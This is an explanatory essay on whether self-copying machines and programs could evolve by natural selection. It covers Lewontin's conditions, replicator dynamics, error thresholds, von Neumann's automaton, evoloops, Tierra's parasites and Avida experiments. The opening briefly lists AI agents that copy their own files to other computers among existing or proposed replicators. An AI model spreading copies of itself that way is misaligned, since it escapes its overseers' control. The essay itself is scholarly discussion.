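# Could self-replicating AI systems evolve and become a form of life?

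## What evolution by natural selection requires, and what scarcity adds

In natural selection, inherited traits spread through a population or vanish from it because they affect how many offspring their bearers leave. Charles Darwin worked this out for animals and plants. Since the middle of the twentieth century, engineers and scientists have designed machines and programs that copy themselves. These include an automaton the mathematician John von Neumann described on paper in the late 1940s, computer programs that compete for memory, AI agents that copy their own files to other computers, and space probes that would build more probes from asteroid rock. Some of these exist and others are only proposals. If such systems competed for the resources they need, would they evolve as organisms do?

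Part of the answer is a matter of definition, since biologists have stated fairly exactly what a population needs in order to evolve.

### Three conditions, none of them chemical

The most cited list of requirements comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals in the population must differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation). The different variants must survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in reproduction). How much parents contribute to later generations must also correlate with how much their offspring contribute (heredity). While these conditions hold, the population will change.

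Lewontin deliberately left cells, DNA and carbon out of the list, and he specified no mechanism of inheritance. He wrote that a population would evolve whether offspring resembled their parents because of genes or culture, and that any entities that vary, reproduce and inherit traits may evolve.

One of his examples is a test-tube experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues. They mixed the building blocks of RNA, a chain molecule that carries genetic information in many viruses, with an enzyme that copies RNA, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. The enzyme made occasional mistakes, and under some conditions the mutant molecules multiplied faster than the original and came to dominate the mixture. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows the copying. With the chemical in the tube, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0. At those rates,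 a resistant mutant that began as one molecule in a million would make up half the RNA in the tube after about 78 minutes, as long as the building blocks lasted. Without the chemical, both doubled every 1.0 minutes, so the mutant's advantage depended on its surroundings as well as its own structure.

Lewontin's wording of the heredity condition was too strict. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) gives a counterexample. Suppose tall individuals leave more offspring than short ones, and height runs in families, but in the next generation height makes no difference to reproduction. The population has become taller even though parents did not pass on their reproductive success. Lewontin's later versions require only that offspring resemble their own parents more than they resemble others in the population, and this is what "heredity" means from here on. Because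 this standard is comparative, a replicator, meaning anything that causes copies of itself to be made in a suitable environment, can be a fairly poor copier and still evolve.

Godfrey-Smith also addresses several points that matter when the population consists of machines. Variation need not be random. If some process steers new variants towards improvement, selection can still operate on them, although it explains less of the result. He also sees no deep theoretical divide between natural and artificial selection, so the theory still applies when a human picks the parents. If people only delete the worst of a hundred programs and the survivors never reproduce, the mix of programs changes, but he would call this at most a fragment of evolution by natural selection. If a program leaves more copies only because nobody switched off its computer, the difference is due to luck rather than better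 code, so it doesn't count either. He therefore describes evolution by natural selection as change due to variation that *causes* different rates of reproduction and that offspring inherit.

### Fitness and the speed of a takeover

Biologists distinguish the genome, the inherited description, from the phenotype, the working system built from it. For a computer program, the genome would be the stored code and the phenotype the running process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* explains a related distinction by the philosopher David Hull. Replicators make copies, while "interactors" interact with the environment as cohesive wholes, and their success there determines which replicators leave more copies. In Spiegelman's tube, one RNA molecule was both genome and phenotype, because its sequence was the inherited description and its folded shape was the working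 system. In a machine, the two can be quite separate, so an improvement to the running system is lost when that system stops unless it has also been made to the stored description.

Fitness is the expected number of offspring that can themselves reproduce. Using the expected number rather than the actual number keeps luck out of the measure. But counting offspring ignores how quickly they are produced. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types that each split into two, one after a day and the other after two days. Both have two offspring, so they are equally fit by this count. But the faster type multiplies by 2 every day and the slower one by only √2, about 1.41, so the faster type takes over. When generation times differ, it makes more sense to compare growth per unit of time. A program that copies itself in half the time has an advantage even if it leaves no more copies per parent.

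The standard formula for what happens next is the replicator equation. Let *x* be the share of the population that belongs to one type, *f* that type's fitness (measured as a growth rate), and *F* the average fitness of the whole population, with each type weighted by its share. Then

dx/dt = x (f − F)

A type's share of the population grows if it is fitter than average and shrinks if it is less fit. The pace also depends on how common the type already is. As a fitter type takes over, the average fitness *F* rises towards that type's fitness, so its share grows more slowly.

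Under this rule, a small advantage can make a rare variant common. Suppose one machine in a million carries a change that lets it leave 5% more offspring than the others. The ratio of variants to ordinary machines then grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation. For the variant to make up half the population, that ratio must grow about a millionfold, which takes ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.05) ≈ 283 generations. An observer would see very little for most of that time, because the variant needs 189 generations to reach 1% of the population. It then takes 94 more to reach half and another 94 to reach 99%.

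A selective advantage can also be much larger than 5%. Lewontin describes an evening primrose in which pollen carrying one version of a gene is 2.7 times as successful as pollen carrying the other, so the inferior version becomes ten times rarer in 2.3 generations. With the same advantage, the variant among the million machines would grow to half the population in about 14 generations.

The equation leaves out chance, which can easily eliminate a new variant that exists in a single copy. In the Moran model, a simple random model in which one individual reproduces and one dies at every step, a single copy of a variant with a 5% advantage takes over a large population only about once in 21 tries. Otherwise it dies out, usually while it is still rare. The 283 generations therefore apply only to a variant that happens to survive. A population that keeps producing improvements will eventually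 have one take over, but it will lose most of them.

### Scarcity and mere differences in growth

Lewontin argued that natural selection requires some types to multiply faster than others but does not require scarcity, although popular accounts of evolution usually combine the two. In his example, two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are already undergoing natural selection if their division times differ. He wrote that competition for something in short supply "is not integral to the argument". Darwin described a plant at the edge of a desert struggling against drought, without mentioning a rival plant.

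The replicator equation, which describes how each type's share of a population changes, applies whether or not the population's size is limited. *Towards a replicator dynamics model of age structured populations* derives it from exponential growth, in which every type multiplies at its own constant rate without limit, by converting the numbers into shares. *Density games* describes the opposite case, in which a variable death rate holds the total population constant, and arrives at the same equation for the shares.

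A type's share of a population can fall even while its numbers hold steady. In the example of the million machines, suppose that ordinary machines leave on average exactly one offspring each before they wear out, while the variant leaves 1.05. If room is unlimited, after 283 generations there are about a million variants and still about a million ordinary machines, so the variant has grown from almost none of the population to half. If the total is instead capped at one million, there are 500,000 of each after 283 generations, and after another 283 only about one ordinary machine is left. The variant's share follows the same curve in both cases, but the number of ordinary machines falls only under the cap.

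Fast growth also can't stay unlimited for long. If the ordinary machines doubled every generation and the variant did 5% better, there would be about 10⁹¹ ordinary machines by the time the variant made up half the population, but the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Eventually a limiting resource, such as memory, energy or money, must cap how many copies can exist.

For this reason some biologists think Lewontin's list is missing an item. In *Stable laws in a changing world*, Pásztor and Meszéna argue that the three conditions are complete only when population regulation, Darwin's "struggle for existence", is added. Variation, heredity and differences in reproduction explain how the make-up of one population shifts. Darwin also wanted to explain why one kind of organism becomes many, and they trace that explanation to two further premises, that populations can grow exponentially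 and that something always limits them. Competitors held back by the same limit tend to exclude one another, which favours variants that escape the shared limit by living differently.

Lennox and Wilson raised a related complaint in 1994. They wanted accounts of selection to distinguish growth that the environment limits from growth that it does not. A reply, *Is pure r-selection really selection?* (1999), argues that the environment limits even uncrowded growth, but grants that the usual accounts cannot draw some important causal distinctions.

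Much of this disagreement is about how broadly to define evolution by natural selection. Lewontin seems right on the narrow point that it doesn't require scarcity, since the proportions of variants in a population do change without it. But anyone asking whether self-copying machines would drive one another out or split into specialists also needs to assume that resources are scarce.

Scarcity also makes it common for one type's success to depend on which other types are present. The classic model is the Hawk–Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973 to explain why animals so rarely fight to the death. Two animals compete for a prize that raises fitness by *b*. A Hawk fights until one animal is badly hurt, which lowers that animal's fitness by *c*, an amount greater than *b*. A Dove backs down. Two Doves split the prize and get *b*/2 each; a Hawk takes all of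 it from a Dove; two Hawks get (*b* − *c*)/2 each on average, which is a loss. Hawks do well among Doves and badly among other Hawks, so neither type can drive out the other, and the population settles where both do equally well, with Hawks making up a share of *b*/*c*. If the prize adds 4 and an injury subtracts 10, 40% of the population are Hawks. A Hawk has no fixed fitness in this model, because its average payoff depends on how common Hawks are.

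The replicator equation, which tracks each type's share of the population, can give wrong results when types differ both in how they affect each other and in how fast they grow on their own. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"*, compare it with the equations ecologists use for interacting species, which track absolute numbers. The two agree if all types grow equally fast in isolation, or if the population grows without bound. They disagree in a bounded population with unequal growth rates, where no equation based on shares alone can correctly describe how the shares change.

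In one of their parameter sets, each unit of type A's density lowers A's growth rate by 3, and each unit of type B's density lowers B's by 4. Each unit of B also lowers A's growth rate by 5, while each unit of A raises B's by 1, roughly as a host feeds a parasite. Suppose both grow at rate 1 when rare and alone. B on its own settles at a density of 1/4, and a few As that arrive there have a growth rate of 1 − 5/4 = −1/4, so A dies out. The replicator equation also predicts this from the interactions. If A's own growth rate is 1.5 instead, its growth rate on arrival is 1.5 − 5/4 = +1/4, and A persists beside B at about 18% of the population. A type that loses every encounter can therefore survive if it copies itself quickly enough between encounters. A forecast about competing machines would need to account for how many there are and what limits them, as well as which one wins head to head.

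### Too little mutation and too much

The replicator equation contains no source of new types. If each type's fitness is fixed, the equation implies that average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness across the population. As the best type displaces the others, the variance falls to zero and improvement stops, so the million machines end up 5% better and stay there. Lewontin filled this gap in 2010 by adding a fourth principle, that new heritable variation keeps occurring. Pásztor and Meszéna list it alongside the original three.

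In biology, the main source of variation is mutation, a change made in copying that can be passed on. Living things can hardly avoid mutation, but computers copy files with almost no errors, so a population of programs may need someone to build the errors in. In some models, populations even evolve to stop mutating.

Most changes to a working system make it worse, so more mutation is not always better. Godfrey-Smith reports an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which a mild downward bias cancels the effect of selection. Twelve individuals differ in wealth, four at each of three levels. Two of the richest leave two offspring each, two of the poorest leave none, and everyone else leaves one. Wealth is strongly inherited, but four of the twelve offspring end up one level poorer than their parents. The new generation therefore has the same distribution of wealth as the old, even though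 the population has variation, heredity and differences in reproduction.

Beyond a certain rate of error the population doesn't even stand still. The chemist Manfred Eigen showed this in 1971 for self-copying molecules, and the argument carries over to any string of symbols. Take a genome *L* symbols long, and let each symbol have a small probability *u* of being miscopied. The best sequence, which Eigen called the master, multiplies σ times as fast as all its mutants, which are equally bad, and no mutant ever changes back. The master's copy fidelity, the share of its offspring that are exact copies, is (1 − u)^L, or very nearly e^(−uL). To hold its ground the master has to make up for its spoiled copies with its faster multiplication, so σ × e^(−uL) must be greater than 1. Rearranged, this gives the error threshold as a limit on length:

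L < ln(σ) / u

With a tenfold advantage and one error per 1,000 symbols, the limit is ln(10) / 0.001, or about 2,300 symbols. The same model gives the share of the population that the master keeps once things settle down:

| Genome length (symbols) | Exact copies among the master's offspring | Master's share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 30% |
| 2,000 | 14% | 4% |
| 2,300 | 10% | about 0.02% |
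| 3,000 | 5% | none |

When a genome is 2,300 symbols long and one copy in ten is exact, a tenfold advantage is barely enough to offset the copying errors. In a longer genome with the same error rate per symbol, the master sequence disappears even though it is still by far the fittest. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* describes how a finite population then drifts through the space of possible sequences, with nothing to keep it near the old optimum.

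The limit grows only with the logarithm of the master's advantage, so a better master helps little. A hundredfold advantage would only double the limit, to 4,600 symbols, while a tenfold cut in the error rate would raise it to 23,000. Long genomes therefore depend mainly on accurate copying, which created a problem for theories about the origin of life. Szilágyi, Kun and Szathmáry (2014) explain in *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* that an error rate of 1%, already optimistic for early molecules, would allow a sequence of only about 100 RNA building blocks, enough to encode a protein of 33 amino acids. But accurate copying requires elaborate machinery, which takes a long genome to encode. *Hypercycle* calls this vicious circle Eigen's paradox.

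The limit is this strict only if every mutant is equally bad, which is seldom true. Many changes to an RNA sequence barely alter the molecule's folded shape, and so barely alter its function. Szilágyi and his co-authors discuss two RNA enzymes for which the tolerable error rate rises from 3.3% to 5.3% in one and from 4.2% to 14.4% in the other if only the shape, rather than the exact sequence, must be kept. They also estimated thresholds for 305 known functional RNA molecules and found that a copier with 99% accuracy per symbol could maintain every one of them. The paradox is therefore less severe, at least for single short genes, but a genome of many genes would still need more accurate copying.

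The inverse relation between genome length and tolerable error rate has held up better than any particular number. In simulations of HIV, *Stochastic Simulations Suggest that HIV-1 Survives Close to Its Error Threshold* found that the threshold was roughly inversely proportional to genome length, as Eigen's theory predicts. A mutation rate that suits a self-copying program of 80 instructions could therefore wreck one of 80,000, unless most changes to the longer program are harmless.

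### Five questions for a self-copying machine

A working standard for life is the Darwinian definition, under which a living thing is a self-sustaining system that can evolve by natural selection. The usual wording is "chemical system", which would rule out software immediately, and biologists and philosophers dispute other parts of the definition too. Whether a machine comes near this standard depends on five questions.

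1. What does the machine copy: a complete description of itself, or only a part that needs someone else's equipment to become a working machine?
2. Where does variation come from? Copying errors are one source, and deliberate redesign is another.
3. What is scarce? If nothing is, types can change their shares without displacing anyone.
4. Who or what decides which copies persist?
5. Does adaptation accumulate, with new improvements building on old ones, or does it level off?

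Spiegelman's test-tube experiment illustrates how a system can meet some of these requirements but not others. The RNA passed on its complete sequence from copy to copy, but it did not make the enzyme that copied it, which the experimenters supplied. Variation came from the enzyme's mistakes. The building blocks were limited, and in some runs the experimenters deliberately kept one of the four in short supply. A mutant that copied itself faster under that shortage then spread. The experimenters chose the conditions but did not select individual molecules. Lewontin reports one mutant suited to the shortage and another suited to the inhibiting chemical. This is adaptation, but it is far from a series of improvements that build on each other.

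## Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

Spiegelman's RNA could not make the enzyme that copied it. Von Neumann asked whether a machine could, without such help, build another machine as complex as itself from simple parts. He lectured on the problem in 1948 and 1949 and worked on a detailed design until about 1953, but never finished it. His colleague Arthur Burks completed the design and edited the main record of von Neumann's work, *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), from a poor lecture transcript and an incomplete manuscript.

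### Can a machine build its equal?

Organisms have offspring as complex as themselves, and over many generations some lineages have become far more complex than their ancestors. A machine tool, by contrast, is more complicated than the parts it makes. More generally, a machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of the product as well as rules for assembling it, so each generation should be simpler than the one before.

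Von Neumann proposed that both observations are correct because machines below some minimum level of complexity can only build simpler machines, while those above it can build machines as complex as themselves or more complex. He used "complexity" to mean roughly the ability to do difficult and involved things, and admitted that he had no way to measure it. He counted parts as a crude substitute and guessed that the threshold was in the millions.

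Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of loose parts. His 1948 version had eight kinds of part: four that handled signals, a rigid girder, a "muscle" that contracted, one that welded and one that cut. He left out fuel and energy, and he did not try to explain how real matter could supply such parts, though he conceded this question might be the more important half of the problem.

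Von Neumann considered a machine that inspects an object, lists its parts and connections, and builds a copy. Such a machine would come close to reproducing if it inspected itself. He chose not to rely on self-inspection because the parts of a machine connect in all directions and are hard to trace, and because he suspected it would lead to logical paradoxes. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (Sayama and Nehaniv, 2024) treats self-inspection as a legitimate second route. It suggests that a machine could scan itself row by row while printing a copy, and that self-copying RNA arguably works similarly, since the strand is its own template.

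### One description, used twice

Von Neumann instead gave the machine a description of itself, in the form of a long chain of parts that works like a punched tape. Three devices use it. The universal constructor, A, can build any machine X if it has a description of X, which it uses up as it works. The copier, B, can duplicate any description. The controller, C, switches the other two on and off in this order:

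1. B copies the description of X without carrying out any of its instructions.
2. A follows one of the copies and builds X.
3. C attaches a remaining copy to X and cuts the pair loose.

Nothing so far is self-reproducing, and neither A, B nor C could reproduce alone. But X can be any machine, including A + B + C. Call this combination M and its description φ(M). If B makes three copies in place of the original, A uses up one and two are left, so parent and offspring get one each:

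M + φ(M) → 2 × [M + φ(M)]

As Burks points out, if B makes only two copies, the parent gives away its last description and cannot reproduce again.

The description must serve as both instructions and something to copy. If A had to build the offspring's description from instructions, those instructions would have to include a description of the description, then a description of that, and so on forever. B avoids this regress by copying the description without interpreting it. Cells divide the work in the same way. One set of molecules copies DNA regardless of what it encodes, and another uses the DNA to make proteins. Von Neumann worked this out several years before biologists discovered the structure of DNA in 1953. Engineers have since applied the scheme to designs for physical factories and to language models that build their own offspring.

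### Which changes offspring inherit

The double use also determines which changes natural selection can work on. Von Neumann added a fourth part, D, which does something unrelated to reproduction. The machine is now A + B + C + D, and its description covers all four parts. He then considered what happens if one element changes at random.

If the change is in the working copy of A, B or C, the machine usually fails to reproduce. For example, the controller might start the copier at the wrong moment. If the change is in the part of the description that specifies A, B or C, the machine still reproduces, but its offspring are usually sterile. If the change is in the description of D, the offspring has an altered part, D′, and can still reproduce. B copies the altered description as faithfully as the old one, so later generations inherit the mutation and selection can act on it.

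In the remaining case, only the working copy of D is damaged. A builds the offspring from the unchanged description, so the offspring has the original D unless the damage makes the copier corrupt the description.

Von Neumann saw no difficulty in adding devices that would rewrite a machine's description according to what the machine had experienced, so that its offspring would inherit improvements it acquired during its lifetime. This would be Lamarckian inheritance. He called it a step in the right direction but did not develop it.

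### Cells on a grid

Floating parts are hard to analyse mathematically, so the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested replacing them with a cellular automaton, an endless grid of square cells, each in one of a fixed number of states. At each step, every cell updates its state by the same rule, based on its current state and those of its four neighbours. Von Neumann used 29 states. One is blank, and others carry signals, combine them or turn blank cells into working parts. The description is a row of cells, and an extendable arm builds the offspring in empty space nearby.

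Von Neumann noted that moving a pattern to new cells on the grid is about as complicated as reproducing it. The machine therefore builds its offspring at a set distance, keeps the cells inactive until they are all in place, and then sends a single starting signal. A machine that reproduces repeatedly must use a new site each time, or it will build its second offspring on top of its first.

*Heredity, Complexity, and Surprise* cites an estimate of 50,000 to 200,000 cells for the whole machine. Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published the first full implementation in 1995, using three extra states to simplify the layout. At 1,000 steps a second, the machine would have taken two years to copy itself, and they had not seen it finish when they published. In 2008 William Buckley published designs that work with the original 29 states. By then, a faster simulation method could produce a copy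 in minutes on a desktop computer. Adam Goucher and Buckley produced a much smaller version in 2012.

| Design | States | Cells in the machine | Cells in the description | Steps per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobili and Pesavento, 1995 | 32 | 6,329 | 145,315 | 63 billion |
| Buckley, 2008 | 29 | 18,589 | 294,844 | 261 billion |
| Goucher and Buckley, 2012 | 32 | 3,957 | 8,920 | 180 million |

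These totals are well below von Neumann's guess of millions, although a grid cell is not the same kind of part as a girder or a muscle. The designs show that it is logically possible for a machine built from simple parts to make a complete copy of itself, but they don't show whether a population of such machines would evolve. In the 1995 design, each machine can reproduce only once, so no variant could leave more than one offspring.

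### Loops that copy and loops that evolve

Patterns that copy themselves are easy to produce on a grid. Under one simple rule, each cell's new state is the remainder when the sum of its neighbours' states is divided by a prime number. Any pattern then produces copies of itself, but the rule alone causes the copying. Crystals pose a similar problem for a definition based only on copying. Von Neumann therefore required a self-reproducing machine to be capable of inheritable mutation as well as copying. Taylor also stresses this point in *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability*.

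Christopher Langton, who founded artificial life as a research field, used a different test in 1984. He required a machine to carry out its instructions and also to copy them to its offspring without interpreting them, but he did not require it to build anything else. The design therefore needed no universal constructor and could be far smaller. *Towards a Framework for Observing Artificial Evolutionary Systems* (2009) puts Langton's loop at 86 cells, on a grid where each cell has eight possible states. The loop is a square ring with a protective sheath, and its instructions circulate inside. They also travel out along an arm, which grows, turns corners and closes into a second loop.

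Langton's loops make exact copies of themselves, so selection has no differences to act on. Langton knew this and wrote in 1986 that such a population still needed variation. Crowding did not produce any variation, because old loops and their debris only clogged the grid.

Hiroki Sayama solved the problem in two stages. He first added a "dissolving" state, which appears wherever cells meet a situation that the rule does not cover. It spreads through the connected pattern and erases it, freeing space for other loops. He then rewrote the rule so that loops could survive many more kinds of disturbance. He published the resulting system, the evoloop, in 1999. Each of its cells can be in one of nine states. When a growing loop hits a neighbour, the collision can scramble its instructions. Many damaged loops dissolve, but some can still reproduce, and their offspring inherit the altered instructions.

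Smaller loops took over because they have fewer instructions to send and need less empty space, so they finish each copy sooner. Sayama's program contained no fitness score, no procedure for choosing winners, and no randomness, so the same starting pattern always leads to the same evolutionary history. Iizuka (2026), in *The Stacked Autoencoder Evolution Hypothesis*, cites the evoloop as a demonstration that competition for space among self-copying loops can produce evolutionary dynamics.

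Sayama and Nehaniv describe several follow-ups. When Salzberg and Sayama recorded the genome of every loop in their simulations, they found much more diversity than anyone had noticed, and the genomes kept changing long after the loops had reached their smallest size. Sayama found that giving loops ways to protect themselves in collisions helped more types coexist. Oros and Nehaniv let colliding loops exchange instructions, a simple form of sex, and later showed that this ability could persist when it was heritable. Even so, one or a few types came to dominate nearly all the evolving systems of this kind. Changing the environment may delay this, but perhaps not indefinitely.

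On the five questions, the automaton and the evoloop compare as follows:

| Question | Von Neumann's automaton | Evoloop |
|---|---|---|
| What does it copy? | A full description, and the machinery that reads and copies it | A ring with its circulating instructions |
| Where does variation come from? | Nowhere, unless someone edits the description | Collisions between loops |
| What is scarce? | Nothing on an endless, empty grid | Space |
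| What decides which copies persist? | Nothing, as there is no competing population | Collisions and copying speed, under the grid's fixed rule |
| Does adaptation accumulate? | Possible in principle, through changes to D | For a time, mostly towards smaller loops |

### Too fragile to evolve upwards

Barry McMullin argued in 2000 that von Neumann's main aim was to explain how complexity could grow through evolution, and that this is missed when people credit him with showing that machines can copy themselves, as they often do. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the same interpretation. Von Neumann's own text supports it. One of the five questions he set himself was whether machines building machines could progress from simpler types to increasingly complicated ones, and he pointed out that conflict between independent machines might set off natural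 selection.

This reading explains why von Neumann wanted a *universal* constructor, even though copying requires far less. If A can build anything that has a description, then changing the description can give the offspring a more complex D, and later generations can become more complex still, with no logical limit. Langton's loop has no universal constructor, so it lacks this route to greater complexity. The evoloop does evolve, but mainly towards smaller size.

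But random changes may never find such a route, even if one exists. Von Neumann expected most mutations to be lethal, and the working designs look even more fragile than his sketch. In the 1995 machine, the description takes up 96% of the cells and there is no D, so almost any change to what it encodes changes the core. The error threshold gives a rough idea of the difficulty. If every miscopied cell were harmful, a description of 145,315 cells could persist only if copying made no more than about one error per 63,000 cells, even with a tenfold reproductive advantage. The machines also need undisturbed space around them. Von Neumann warned that contact with other active machines could cause "unforeseeable malfunctions", so competing machines would tend to wreck each other before selection could act.

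In 2011 Yinusa and Nehaniv tested how changes to the description of a von Neumann machine affected its reproduction. Some changes stopped reproduction or produced offspring that did not work. Others were harmless and heritable, and some made a lineage more complex. This confirms that such machines can become more complex through inherited changes, but the researchers wrote the changes by hand, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often they would arise by chance.

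The objection seems right about the machines people have designed so far, but much weaker against von Neumann's scheme itself. Organisms also separate the description from the machinery that uses it, and they have evolved enormous complexity while the code that translates genes into proteins has barely changed. The difference between organisms and the designed machines may lie in how they handle faults. Von Neumann observed that engineers build computers to stop at the first error so that someone can find it, while an organism works around most errors and keeps running.

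Sayama got some of this tolerance by changing the grid's rule, but only for a machine that builds loops. *Heredity, Complexity, and Surprise* places evolvable loops between von Neumann's "powerful yet fragile" machine and "more robust yet trivial" ones. Sayama and Nehaniv's list of open problems still includes a population of universal constructors that can survive collisions and evolve by natural selection.

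## Tierra and Avida: programs that compete for memory and processor time

Von Neumann's machine stops working after almost any change to its core. The ecologist Thomas Ray faced the same problem with ordinary computer code, where nearly every random change breaks the program. He therefore built Tierra, a simulated computer with a machine language designed to tolerate mutation. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) put one self-copying program into Tierra's memory and let its descendants compete for space and processor time. Researchers call such programs digital organisms.

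Ray also simulated the computer for safety. Programs that evolved in real machine code might become viruses that are hard to eradicate because their code keeps changing. Tierra's programs are only data to the computer that runs the simulation.

### The soup, the slicer and the reaper

Tierra's language has only 32 instructions. In an ordinary machine language, an instruction to jump to another part of a program usually includes an exact address, and a mutation in it sends the processor to the wrong place. In Tierra, a jump is followed by a short pattern of two do-nothing instructions, 0 and 1, and the processor goes to the nearest complementary pattern. For example, a jump followed by 0001 leads to the nearest 1110. Ray took the idea from proteins, which find their partners by matching shapes, without coordinates.

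The memory, or "soup", holds 60,000 instructions. Each program can write only to its own block and to a second block where it assembles its offspring, but it can read and run any other program's code.

A routine called the slicer gives the programs short turns on the processor. If all turns are equally long, short programs have the advantage because they finish copying sooner. Ray could also make each turn proportional to the program's length, so that size made no difference, or give large programs even longer turns to favour them.

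When memory is about 80% full, a second routine, the reaper, starts deleting programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom and move up as those above them are deleted. A program moves up faster if it makes errors and can move back down if it succeeds at certain difficult instructions. Ray told the *Messenger*, a University of Delaware magazine, that without the reaper the programs would live forever and leave no room for new ones.

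Tierra mutates programs mainly by flipping bits. It flips a random bit somewhere in memory for about every 10,000 instructions it executes, much as cosmic rays damage DNA, and about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy. It also occasionally executes an instruction slightly wrongly, for example by adding two instead of one.

The ancestor is 80 instructions long, and 48 of those are do-nothing markers. It finds the marker patterns at its beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, requests a block of memory that size and copies itself into it one instruction at a time. This self-inspection, which von Neumann avoided, works here because a program is a simple row of symbols. Like Spiegelman's RNA, the program is both genome and working machine. At Ray's copying error rates, between 92% and 97% of the ancestor's offspring would be exact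 copies if nothing else went wrong.

Ray wrote the ancestor to test the simulator, and it could only copy itself. It executes 839 instructions to make its first offspring and 813 for each one after that. A single ancestor filled the soup to the reaper's limit with about 375 programs and their unfinished offspring after about 400,000 instructions. That took about two minutes on Ray's laptop, which executed 12 million instructions an hour.

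### Parasites and their parasites

One bit flip in the ancestor can produce a parasite. The ancestor marks its end with the pattern 1110 and the start of its copying routine with 1100. If a mutation changes the third symbol of 1100 to a 1, the program finds an end marker too early. It measures its length as 45 instructions and copies only those, so its offspring has no copying routine.

The offspring cannot reproduce alone. But when it calls for a copying routine, Tierra searches a few hundred instructions in each direction, and if an intact program lies within range, the parasite's processor runs that program's routine to copy the parasite. The host loses nothing directly, but the parasite competes with it and can reproduce faster because it has only 45 instructions to copy. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

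The parasites could not displace their hosts completely. When hosts became rare, most parasites had none within range, so their calls failed, and the errors moved them up the reaper's queue. The hosts then recovered. With mutation switched off, the two populations rose and fell in cycles like those of predators and prey.

In some runs, programs of 79 instructions took over. At least some of these could resist the 45-instruction parasite. When Ray placed one parasite between two resistant programs, it quickly disappeared. Parasites kept appearing in populations of resistant hosts but failed to spread, except that occasionally a 51-instruction parasite succeeded. It descended directly from the 45-instruction type, with seven new instructions in place of one, and could coexist with the resistant host. Ray tested 14 other 51-instruction parasites, and none could invade.

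Ray also found "hyper-parasites", which exploit parasites. One is 80 instructions long and differs from the ancestor in 19 of them. When a parasite runs the hyper-parasite's copying routine, control never returns to the parasite's code. The parasite's processor continues into instructions that load it with the hyper-parasite's location and length, and from then on it copies the hyper-parasite. Hyper-parasites drove the ordinary parasites to extinction.

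The survivors were close relatives, and a 61-instruction type that could reproduce only next to a similar program spread among them. One of its jumps went to the end of the program just before it in memory, and execution continued from there into its own first instruction. Relying on neighbours let these programs use shorter marker patterns, but it also let a 27-instruction cheater sit between two of them and capture the processor as execution passed from one to the other.

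Ray had programmed none of these relationships. The early programs gained an advantage by copying themselves with less processor time, but much of the later evolution produced ways to exploit other programs or resist exploitation. Some of the variation came from the parasites, which made copying errors and moved pieces of code between programs, so evolution could continue after Ray switched off the built-in mutations.

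Parasites also affected how many types could coexist. With mutation off and short programs favoured, Ray started with hosts of 20 different lengths. After 30 million instructions, only the eight shortest remained. When he added the 45-instruction parasite to the same starting hosts, 16 types survived, including the parasite. He compared it to a keystone species, which keeps a few strong competitors from excluding the rest.

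### Extra processor time for computing

Avida is a later platform in which each program has private memory. A program cannot run its neighbour's copying routine, so Tierra's kind of parasite does not arise. Programs also receive processor time in proportion to their length, which removes the simple advantage of being short. A program can reproduce faster than others by copying itself more efficiently or by gaining extra processor time for computing logic functions.

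*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used this arrangement to study how complex features evolve. Programs could read strings of 32 binary digits and output an answer. A program received more processor time the first time in its life that it correctly computed each of nine logic functions. The language had only one logic instruction, nand, which outputs 0 where both inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. Programs had to build the other functions from it.

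The hardest function, EQU, outputs a 1 wherever the two inputs match. It needs at least five nand operations, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions and couldn't reproduce. Performing a function multiplied a program's processor time by 2ⁿ, where *n* is the smallest number of nand operations the function needs. The simplest functions therefore doubled processor time, and EQU multiplied it by 32. A program that performed all nine functions would get about 33.5 million times the processor time of an equally long program that performed none.

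Each population began with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions, which could copy themselves but could not compute any of the functions. Fifteen of the instructions handled copying and the rest were filler. Each of the ancestor's offspring carried an average of 0.225 new mutations. Each new program replaced either its parent or one of the parent's eight neighbours, which kept the population at 3,600. The runs lasted nearly 16,000 generations, measured by the ancestor's copying speed.

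| Functions that earned processor time | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU produced more genotypes, about 21.5 million on average, compared with 12.2 million for those rewarded for all nine functions. They failed to evolve EQU because selection did not preserve any of the partial steps. No particular step was essential, however. The 360 populations in the middle row covered every way of leaving out one or two simpler functions, and EQU evolved in at least one population for each combination left out.

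Lenski and colleagues could trace a complete line of descent, which fossils do not allow. In one population, the line leading to the first program with EQU had 111 steps at which an offspring differed from its parent. Of these, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it. The step just before EQU appeared destroyed the simpler NAND function and cut fitness by more than half. When the researchers undid that mutation in the first program with EQU, EQU disappeared. So the lineage had needed a change that was very harmful when it arose. In that program, EQU depended on 35 of the 60 instructions, and 22 of these also served simpler functions.

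An obvious objection is that the researchers rigged the experiment by rewarding useful intermediate steps. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such steps, and that EQU didn't evolve when they removed the rewards. This is a good answer if the question is whether selection can build complex functions, but it doesn't tell us how often an environment that nobody designed would reward similar steps.

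### How the supply of resources limits the number of types

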